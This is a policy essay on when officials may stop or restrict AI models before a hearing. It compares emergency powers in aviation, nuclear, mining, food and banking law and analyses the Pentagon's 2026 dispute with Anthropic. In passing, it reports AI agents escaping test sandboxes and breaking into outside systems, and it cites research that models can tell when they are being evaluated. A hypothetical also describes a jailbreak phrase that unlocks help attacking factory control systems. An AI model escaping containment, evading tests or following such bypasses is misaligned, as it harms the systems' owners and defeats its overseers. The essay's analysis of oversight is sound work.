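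In urgent cases the Commission can act before hearing the provider, but nobody knows yet how fast it would be. Its record in competition law is discouraging. In 2019 it imposed interim measures in a competition case for the first time in 18 years, against the chipmaker Broadcom. It took 112 days from setting out its provisional case to issue the order. Competition rules require a hearing first, which explains part of the delay.

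Italy's data protection authority was much quicker with ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy almost at once. It restored access about four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for. An ordinary regulator can evidently act within days if the law lets it act before a hearing and its officials are willing.

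### The developers' own pauses

Developers also stopped some work themselves in 2026, before any court made them. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

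OpenAI's pause after an agent's escape on 20 September was broader, covering the training of all its most capable models. The company said it would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that a few days later the company said it was holding back a version of Astra, its flagship model, that had failed safety evaluations.

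A developer's own pause removes most of the need for an emergency order while it lasts. OpenAI announced the September pause five days after the escape. It knew which training run was involved and could stop it without a hearing. An official order to stop the same training would achieve little and would probably fail the necessity step of the proportionality test.

OpenAI alone decided what to pause in August, for how long and when it was safe to continue. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next publicized escape came 23 days later. The new safeguards clearly left a gap, though the pause may still have had some value. The pauses are also poor evidence that developers will restrain themselves without legal pressure, because Florida had been suing OpenAI since June and California was investigating it by September.

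Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company that voluntarily ends a practice can't have the case dismissed as moot unless it is absolutely clear that the practice could not reasonably be expected to start again. An AI developer that pauses a disputed practice therefore gives the court time to rule without ending the lawsuit.

The sensible use of that time is for the state and OpenAI to ask a judge for an agreed order that makes the pause binding until an outside expert has checked the testing environment. A judge can sign such an order within a day or two. It would be much milder than the ban on new models that Uthmeier wants, since it would hold OpenAI to something close to its own promise. If OpenAI refused, the state could cite that refusal when it asked the judge for an injunction.

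### Harm within hours and secret evidence

Some attacks will be over before anyone can reach a judge. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The basis for his figures is unclear. Even a well-prepared restraining order usually takes about a day, because lawyers have to gather sworn evidence and find a judge, and that is too slow if AI agents are moving through a hospital's network at two in the morning.

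Even an official with the power to order a shutdown may, like ordinary procedure, be too slow to stop an attack. Someone has to discover the attack, work out whose model is behind it and persuade the official that the report is true. By then the developer has usually heard about the attack and has its own reasons to stop it. For harm that unfolds within hours, the developer's monitoring and off switch matter most. A government order helps only if officials know of the attack while it is under way and the developer can't be reached, can't stop it or refuses to.

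The June dispute over Fable 5 comes closest to a refusal, at least on the administration's account. The main obstacle to going to court then was that the government had no obvious claim to bring, because Anthropic had apparently broken no rule. Speed was a lesser problem, since judges hear emergencies at weekends. Congress could allow the Attorney General to seek a restraining order on evidence of grave danger, whether or not the developer was at fault. A judge would still have to grant the order, so no official could shut down a model alone.

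Surveillance law offers a model for the few hours before a judge is available. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent immediately, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let an official issue an order immediately, but it would lapse unless a judge approved it.

Secret evidence is a separate problem, and courts have some experience with it. In March 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge issued a restraining order the next day and considered classified statements in private. The magazine's lawyers could read the statements after getting security clearances, but its editors couldn't because they declined to get clearances. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed much the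 same information.

A developer could contest secret evidence in the same way, through cleared lawyers and engineers, though they would need more than a day to check a technical claim. The hardest case is intelligence so sensitive that the government won't show it even to a judge. The government can refuse to disclose state secrets in a civil case, but then it can't use them to prove its claim. It could act on such evidence only if it had a power that requires no judge's approval, and then neither the developer nor a court could check whether the danger was real.

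## Which facts should justify an exceptional power

If an official may stop a model before a hearing, the legislature has to decide which facts permit it. A loose rule would let the official bypass ordinary enforcement whenever it was inconvenient, but a very strict one would prevent the official from stopping an attack in progress. The legislature could base the rule on five criteria: how severe the harm would be, how soon it would occur, whether it would be reversible, how good the evidence is, and whether a milder measure would work.

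### What goes wrong with a single criterion

The severity of the possible harm should be considered first, since preventing a small loss doesn't justify switching off a model that millions of people use. But severity alone would justify stopping almost any frontier model at any time, because someone can always describe how it might contribute to a disaster.

Harm is imminent if it will probably happen before ordinary enforcement could prevent it, so imminence depends on how fast ordinary enforcement is. If officials expect an attack in three weeks, a court that can issue a restraining order in a day or two can act in time, but an agency that must first complete a three-month investigation cannot. Imminence alone should not justify an exceptional power, because it would also cover trivial harms, such as an AI billing agent being about to send a thousand customers the wrong invoice.

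Irreversible harm is a reason to act early. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't erase a terrorist's knowledge of how to grow a pathogen. The clearest case in AI is a developer that is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can recall them afterwards. But many irreversible harms are small, such as an agent reading one private email. A shutdown can also do permanent damage, for instance if a start-up that depends on the model goes bankrupt within a week.

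Requiring good evidence protects developers from enforcement based on rumours or rivals' complaints. But an official who considered only the strength of the evidence would pursue the breaches that are easiest to prove, such as a missed filing date. The evidence also has to concern the danger, because proof that a developer departed from its own safety framework doesn't prove that anyone is at risk.

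The last criterion is that milder measures have failed or that none would work in time. If officials could act only after milder measures had failed, they would have to send a warning letter and wait for the developer to ignore it, even during an attack. This criterion is not sufficient by itself, because it would let an official shut down a model whose developer had ignored three letters about a missing form.

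A sensible rule would let an official act only on finding that serious harm is reasonably likely to occur before ordinary enforcement could prevent it, and that no milder measure would work in time. The more severe and irreversible the harm, the less evidence the official should need.

### Emergency tests in other industries

American law already gives officials emergency powers over aircraft, nuclear plants, mines, food factories and banks.

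| Industry | Legal test | Who decides | When the company gets a hearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation | A safety emergency requires immediate action | Head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Possibly only afterwards; it can go to an appeals court within 60 days |
| Nuclear power | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the breach was wilful | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | It can challenge the order's immediate effect at once and has 20 days to demand a full hearing |
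| Mining | Death or serious injury could reasonably be expected before anyone corrects the condition | The inspector at the mine | It has 30 days to apply, and a hearing must follow quickly |
| Food | Reasonable probability that the food will cause serious illness or death, and the facility is responsible | Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Within two working days |
| Banking | Capital below fixed ratios | The bank's federal regulator | Normally at least 14 days to answer a proposed order; an appeal afterwards if the regulator acts at once |

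Aviation has the loosest test. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the FAA Administrator only has to be "of the opinion" that an emergency exists. The Administrator can act without notice but must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. In the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the acting Administrator relied on wreckage and satellite data that showed "some similarities" between the crashes and made a shared cause possible, but he did not claim to know what had gone wrong. The evidence was modest, but a third crash could have killed another planeload of passengers.

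The FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX despite its wide discretion. It kept saying the aircraft was safe while regulators in dozens of other countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). By the time the FAA acted, Boeing was recommending a suspension, as FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal* reports. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not repair it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

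The FAA sometimes grounds aircraft when nobody has died. It grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires, and many 737 MAX 9s in January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. The 2024 grounding lasted about three weeks because airlines could inspect and secure the panels, whereas the 2019 order lasted 20 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022) explains how an airworthiness directive, the agency's ordinary tool for requiring repairs, replaced the 2019 order for the existing American fleet.

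The NRC's rule is more precise about evidence. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* allows a company to ask the presiding officer to set aside an order's immediate effect, and gives NRC staff five days to reply. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime and must uphold its immediate effect if there is "adequate evidence" for it. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), a licensing board explained that this means more than uncorroborated suspicion but less than the usual civil standard of more likely than not, and compared it to the probable cause police need for an arrest. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified that the company must first produce evidence against the order, but the staff must persuade the presiding officer that it is justified.

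On 24 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC had only initial findings, and no accident had happened. It said it no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation, a reason it repeated in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Milder measures had a poor record at the plant. Between 1970 and 1987 the NRC had issued eight notices of violation, and the utility had paid $485,000 in penalties, according to LegiStorm's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a summary of a federal audit. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant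 Shut for Napping* reports that the plant stayed closed for two years.

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, a single mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can decide on the spot which part of the mine it affects and order nearly everyone out of that part. FMSHRC, the federal commission that hears mine-safety disputes, quotes the definition of imminent danger as a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. This definition makes the same comparison as the test described above, but it compares the time until harm with the time needed for a repair instead of the time needed for a hearing. Neither the commission nor a court may suspend the inspector's order while it hears the company's challenge, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 30, §817*.

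An order reproduced by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) closed part of a mine after a hand-held detector showed more than 9.9% methane, which can explode in air at concentrations of about 5% to 15%. Few people would dispute that danger, but other cases are harder. At a mine run by Utah Power & Light, an inspector took two diesel loading vehicles out of service because their drivers had severe blind spots and might hit someone. According to *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R*, a summary on the website Ezel, a judge upheld the order, but the full commission overturned it in 1991 because a serious hazard that may cause harm at some future time is not an imminent danger.

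A weakness in an AI model's safeguards is often more like the drivers' blind spots than like methane, because it will probably harm someone eventually but nobody can say when. The same section of the U.S. Code sets out a slower procedure for mine conditions that have "not yet resulted in an imminent danger" and that existing technology cannot correct. The inspector notifies the company, and the government investigates further before deciding whether to order people out. An AI statute could copy this procedure for weaknesses that are serious but not yet urgent.

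The FDA can suspend a food factory's registration, without which the factory cannot sell food in the United States. It first used this power in November 2012, against Sunland, a New Mexico peanut-butter maker linked to a salmonella outbreak that made 42 people ill. By then Sunland had recalled its products and stopped production, but it was preparing to start again. The FDA had records showing that the company had shipped some batches after its own tests found salmonella. The planned restart was dangerous, so the suspension was justified even though the plant was idle. An official could treat an AI developer the same way if it had paused a dangerous training run but planned to resume it before fixing the fault.

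The more people an order affects, the more senior the official who has to sign it. A mine inspector can clear part of a mine, and the order may end within hours, as one did in a case decided by the Fourth Circuit (1974), a federal appeals court. But only the Commissioner of the FDA can suspend a food factory, and the head of the FAA signed the order that grounded a whole type of aircraft. An order to withdraw a popular AI model would affect more people than any of these, which is a good reason to reserve it for a cabinet member or the head of an agency.

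Emergency orders in these industries also tend to allow an orderly stop. The FAA let aircraft already in the air finish their flights and allowed flights without passengers for repairs and testing. Peach Bottom had 36 hours to shut down, and a change to the methane order let workers build seals. An order against an AI model could similarly give agents an hour to finish payments or hand them over, and let engineers keep running the model to repair it.

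### Fixed numbers or judgement

Banking regulators rely most on numbers. In the 1980s they let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the eventual cost to taxpayers grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which ties the regulator's steps to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank that falls below the required ratios has to limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, the regulator generally has to put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless another step would work better.

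In April 2009 regulators gave BankUnited, a large Florida savings bank that was critically short of capital, 20 days to find a buyer or merge. They closed it on 21 May. The failure still cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $4.9 billion, because capital ratios fall only after a bank has recorded its losses. Silicon Valley Bank is a better example of this problem, because its ratios left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. It still counted as well capitalized when it collapsed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

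With a fixed numerical limit, companies know in advance what is allowed, and an official can't easily spare a friend or punish a critic. But the number has to measure something closely connected to the danger. Methane concentration does, because the chemistry of a methane explosion is well understood. AI has no such measure yet. Training compute indicates roughly how capable a model may be, but not whether its safeguards work or whether anyone is misusing it. A developer could easily game a limit based on a test score by training its model to score just below it.

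Numbers are more useful for simple facts that an outsider can check. For example, a law could give a developer four hours to confirm that an escaped agent has stopped, and let an official step in if the developer could not. The four-hour limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but both sides would know when the time was up. The official would still have to judge whether the danger justified a wider order.

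### Waiting for harm under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act's numerical trigger is ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Its triggers for loss of control, sabotage and concealment rely on judgement and do not require any victims.

For an AI system that is under control but dangerous, the numerical trigger comes too late. The FAA didn't need a death to ground the 787, and a mine inspector doesn't wait for an explosion before acting. Waiting can be deadly, as it was with the 737 MAX, which the FAA grounded only after a second crash.

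The figures would also be hard to establish during an emergency. If an agent disrupts a payment network on Monday morning, nobody will know by noon whether the losses have reached $100 million. Doctors may need weeks to connect ten deaths in different hospitals to one model's faulty advice.

The trigger can also apply after the danger has passed. Under the text before the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security has to determine that an incident "has occurred", not that it is continuing or likely to happen again. If a model did $100 million of damage in March and its developer fixed the model in April, the Secretary could still issue an order in May. The trigger would not prevent a harsh order, though a court might well overturn one as disproportionate.

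A press article on the website of Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), describes the bill's graduated framework as a way for regulators to respond to the severity of a threat. In the bill's text, however, the framework covers only what companies may have to be technically able to do, and the one clause that lets the Secretary order such steps requires an incident first. Congress could let the Secretary order the milder steps, such as suspending an account or disabling one capability, on evidence of a credible risk, and reserve a full shutdown for an incident or an imminent danger.

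Under the bill, loss of control depends on whether a system pursued an unintended goal, which could be hard to decide. Adam Thierer told Reason that the system in the Hugging Face case "was directed to do something, and then did it". On his account, the goal was intended but the method was not, so a lawyer could argue that there was no loss of control. A victim has no reason to care about this distinction. A better trigger would be that an AI system is inside someone else's computers without permission and its developer has not stopped it, whatever its goal.

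### Proving harm that has not happened

If officials may act on predicted harm, they will have to rely largely on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To predict a catastrophe, an official has to show that the model can give dangerous help, that users can get past the safeguards, that the help goes beyond what they could find elsewhere, and that someone will use it.

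Evaluators can often prove that safeguards fail, because another team can repeat the same requests and see whether it gets the same answers. It is harder to prove that a model can give dangerous help, particularly in biology, where a convincing written protocol may fail in a real laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons, though it had not confirmed this. That was a reasonable precaution for a company to take with its own product, but failing to rule out a danger would be too low a standard for a stop order, since an official could apply it to nearly every new model.

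Evaluations can also miss dangers, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out a model's full ability, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

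False alarms also matter. Suppose that 5% of new models could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that a test flags 90% of those models but also 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so only about 32% of flagged models would be dangerous. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flagged a model, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to about 81%. In practice the tests would share some assumptions, so the second would raise the chance by less.

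A one-in-three chance of that danger would justify delaying a release for a week while experts ran more tests, but not withdrawing a model permanently. No evaluation can show how likely a capable criminal is to use the model next week, so that evidence has to come from intelligence reports or signs of actual misuse. Today's evaluations can therefore support short, narrow orders, especially before release, but a longer order needs evidence from outside the laboratory.

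### The criteria applied to three cases

The three cases below are invented.

A developer discovers that one of its agents has read some files on a supplier's server. It closes the gap the same day but takes 25 days to report the incident to California, when SB 53 allows 15. Next, outside researchers find a phrase that, in about a third of attempts, gets a popular model to help break into factory control systems. Other public models give some of the same help. Finally, an experimental agent has escaped from a sandbox and is copying files from a shipping company, which has traced the traffic to the developer's cloud account.

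| | Late report | Partial failure of safeguards | Agent still attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Low | Possibly very high | Moderate and rising |
| Imminence | None, since the gap is closed | Uncertain | Harm is happening now |
| Irreversibility | Low | High once an attacker has the help | High for copied files |
| Evidence | Conclusive about the breach | Strong on the bypass, weak on the extra danger | Strong if the trace is right |
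| Milder measure | Penalty and better procedures | Block the affected requests | The developer stops the agent |
| Proportionate response | Ordinary enforcement | A short deadline for a repair, with a temporary block | An immediate order if the developer doesn't stop it |

For the late report, the company should pay a civil penalty well below the $1 million maximum and fix its reporting procedure. Reasonable judges would differ over whether the delay was a clerical failure or a sign that the company reports only the incidents it expects others to discover. A judge who suspected the second would support a demand for the company's complete incident records, but neither view would justify stopping a model.

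The safeguard failure is the hardest case, and it resembles the dispute over Fable 5 in June. Suppose the bypass creates a 0.05% chance each day of an attack that would cost $20 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a day. Blocking requests about factory control systems would prevent 90% of that loss and cost users $3 million a day. Suspending the whole model would prevent all of it but cost $30 million a day. The block would have a net benefit of $6 million a day, while the suspension would have a net cost of $20 million a day.

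A suspension is better than doing nothing once the expected loss exceeds $30 million a day, but the necessity step of the proportionality test compares it with the block. The suspension costs $27 million a day more than the block and prevents only the tenth of the loss that the block would not. It is therefore the better choice only when the expected loss exceeds $270 million a day, which means a daily chance of attack above 1.35%.

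Nobody would know these figures so exactly, and judges would disagree about them. A judge who thought the other public models gave nearly the same help would put the extra danger close to zero and might allow only a deadline for repair. If criminals were already sharing the phrase online, another judge might order the block within hours. If the phrase gave help with a pathogen instead of factory software, and the developer could not block those requests reliably, many judges would accept a short suspension on the same evidence, because the possible loss would be far larger and irreversible.

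In the third case, the official should first call the developer, whose engineers can stop the agent in minutes. If they do, the danger has ended and the official does not need an exceptional power, although a penalty may follow. If nobody answers within an hour, or the developer wants to finish the test, the official should order the developer to stop the run, cancel the agent's passwords and keep the records. The order should not cover the developer's public chatbot unless there is evidence that it poses the same danger.

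Judges would probably agree on stopping the run but might disagree about how much further to go. If the experimental agent uses the same underlying model as thousands of customers' agents, one judge might suspend those too until engineers understood the escape. Another would wait for a sign of a second attack, because the public version has safeguards that the test version lacked. They might also disagree about what the trace shows, since an attacker could have hijacked the developer's cloud account. Stopping the run would then do nothing, and the developer would have to shut the intruder out.

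### Deliberate and repeated breaches

A developer that breaks a rule on purpose, or for the third time, deserves a larger penalty than one that makes an honest mistake. It is more to blame, and if it has been penalized before, the earlier penalty was evidently too small to deter it. But neither intent nor repetition makes harm more imminent. If the developer in the first case had deliberately sent its report late, the state would have a good reason to seek the maximum penalty, but nobody would be in more danger.

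The NRC handled danger and punishment separately at Peach Bottom. It closed the plant in March 1987 to remove a danger and imposed a fine of $1.25 million, then its largest ever, in August 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The plant's past violations still mattered to the shutdown, but as evidence about the future. In the shutdown order, quoted in UCS's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the NRC wrote that the company "has been unable to implement effective corrective action". Given that record, the NRC could not rely on another promise of improvement as a milder alternative to closing the plant.

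However, the NRC's rules also allow it to make an order effective immediately if a breach was wilful, even without an urgent danger. It used this power against Safety Light, a small Pennsylvania company that made glow-in-the-dark signs with radioactive tritium. Between 2001 and 2003 the company missed at least 11 monthly payments into a fund for cleaning up its contaminated site, and used the money to pay staff and suppliers. The NRC learned of this in November 2003 but did not suspend the company's licences until December 2004. Safety Light had paid everything it owed by the end of that month. The licensing board upheld the immediate suspension because the company had known about the payments and chosen not to make them. The board did not decide whether there was an urgent danger, but noted that a recent inspection seemed to suggest there wasn't.

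The board explained that the NRC depends on companies to obey its rules voluntarily, so a deliberate breach undermines its confidence in them. AI regulators depend on developers in much the same way. But the NRC waited more than a year before acting, so it had time to hold a hearing first. A legislature writing an AI statute should not copy a rule that treats a breach of trust as an emergency.

Deliberate breaches should count only as evidence about what the developer will do next. Suppose a developer has twice lied to officials by saying it had disconnected a test environment from the internet. When a third agent escapes, an official can reasonably reject the developer's word and order it to stop the tests until an outside expert has checked the connection. If the developer had instead lied twice about when it filed a report, the official should seek a much larger fine and leave its models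 running.

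## How exceptional powers are misused, and what restrains them

Criteria for an exceptional power help only if officials apply them honestly. An official who can act before a hearing may also use the power for reasons that have little to do with danger. There are four main kinds of misuse:

- The official punishes a critic, citing a danger that he would have tolerated in a quieter company.
- The official demands a concession unrelated to safety in return for lifting a restriction. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. In August the company agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from those sales to get licences. If the chips threatened national security, the payment did nothing to reduce the threat.
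- The official favours a rival by restricting only one of several similar products, so that customers move to the others.
- The official keeps a measure in force after the danger has passed, perhaps because it gives the government bargaining power.

Misuse is hard to prove because motives are often mixed. An official may dislike a company whose model is in fact dangerous. The useful test is whether he would have issued the same order against a company he liked, but the evidence for that is mostly in internal papers that outsiders rarely see. A lawsuit over Anthropic's military contracts made an unusual number of such papers public.

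### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies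 put defence orders first, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

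The government's reasons come mainly from a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations, had questioned one use of its technology, and had attacked the Pentagon in the press.

Soldiers can't safely depend on software if its maker may object halfway through a mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But it doesn't justify stopping a shipping company that carries army supplies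 from using Claude for its invoices, which Hegseth's announcement did.

### Two rulings on the same facts

Hegseth made his designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The government's words and actions do not fit a sincere fear of sabotage. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here". By April, agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

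Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because the company had no chance to answer the technical claims before the designation. The central claim, that Anthropic could reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, was wrong, and the government stopped making it. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin found that a supplier openly arguing over contract terms isn't an adversary in that sense. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

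The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge to the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 8 April refused to suspend it. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control of wartime purchasing, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. But they accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and set an early hearing for 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

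On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority saw no need for malice because the 2018 Act refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", but the dissenting judge thought the Act did require malicious intent. The majority also held that Hegseth's failure to follow the Act's advance procedures was harmless, and that he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Lin had read the same incidents differently, noting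 that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked with it to solve the problem, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the 2018 Act, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader measures (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit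 Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

The two courts disagree about motive, but they were judging measures of different breadth. A Pentagon that wanted only a dependable supplier might have signed the narrower exclusion. It would not have needed a boycott by every military contractor, which makes sense mainly as a punishment. Lin's reading is therefore more convincing for the broader measures.

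Neither designation was a stop order, and Claude stayed on sale to the public. But officials used a law against sabotage to penalize a developer for insisting on limits it considered necessary for safety. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in a brief that no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

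### Export controls as a threat

Michael is now also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, where he handles the government's relationship with AI developers and how they report incidents. In October 2026 The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the June order as proof that the government would act, and said it came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to pull back the model.

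A regulator gets little cooperation if nobody believes its threats, so Michael's statement is partly what Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend. But in their pyramid, regulators punish companies for breaking legal duties. Much of the cooperation the government wants from AI developers, such as early access to new models, is voluntary. Export law is meant to keep dangerous technology from particular foreign users, and a company's unwillingness to cooperate doesn't make its model more useful to them.

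Officials have also attributed the June order partly to Anthropic's attitude. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If Anthropic did refuse a quick repair, that was relevant to whether a milder measure would work. But in March the Pentagon also cited lost trust, and an official can make that claim about any company that argues back.

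### What courts have stopped and let stand

American presidents have many emergency powers, and most are easier to invoke than to stop using. In 2018 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, listed 123 statutory powers available to a president who declares a national emergency. Congress had passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control such declarations, after discovering that one from 1933 was still in force. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis every year for more than four decades.

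The main export control statute lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept its rules in force through a declared emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress passed a new statute in 2018.

The leading case on improvised powers is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to seize them. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. If Congress voted down a shutdown power for AI, a president who then ordered a shutdown without clear authority in another statute would be in a similar position.

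The June order did claim a statutory basis, so the closer precedent is *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under the 1977 emergency-powers law, which allows a president to "regulate" importation. Six justices held that this word doesn't include a power to tax. A developer could similarly argue that a power over exports doesn't cover a foreigner typing questions into a chatbot.

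| Measure | What the courts did | Time from the measure to the ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure of steel mills, 1952 | Stopped it | 55 days |
| Transfer of claims against Iran to a tribunal, 1981 | Let it stand | About 5 months |
| Ban on the WeChat app, 2020 | Blocked it temporarily | Before it took effect |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025 | Stopped them | About a year |
| Government-wide ban on Anthropic and contractor boycott, 2026 | Blocked them temporarily, then ruled them unlawful | 27 days, then 181 days |
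| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 Act | Let it stand | 206 days |

Courts have been most willing to stop measures that went beyond the words of a statute, and have mostly deferred where Congress wrote a broad law or had long tolerated similar practices. A policy can survive a defeat in court if another law supports it. Trump announced a new tariff under a different statute on the day he lost the tariff case, and Hegseth's second legal basis survived when his first failed.

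### Powers used too late

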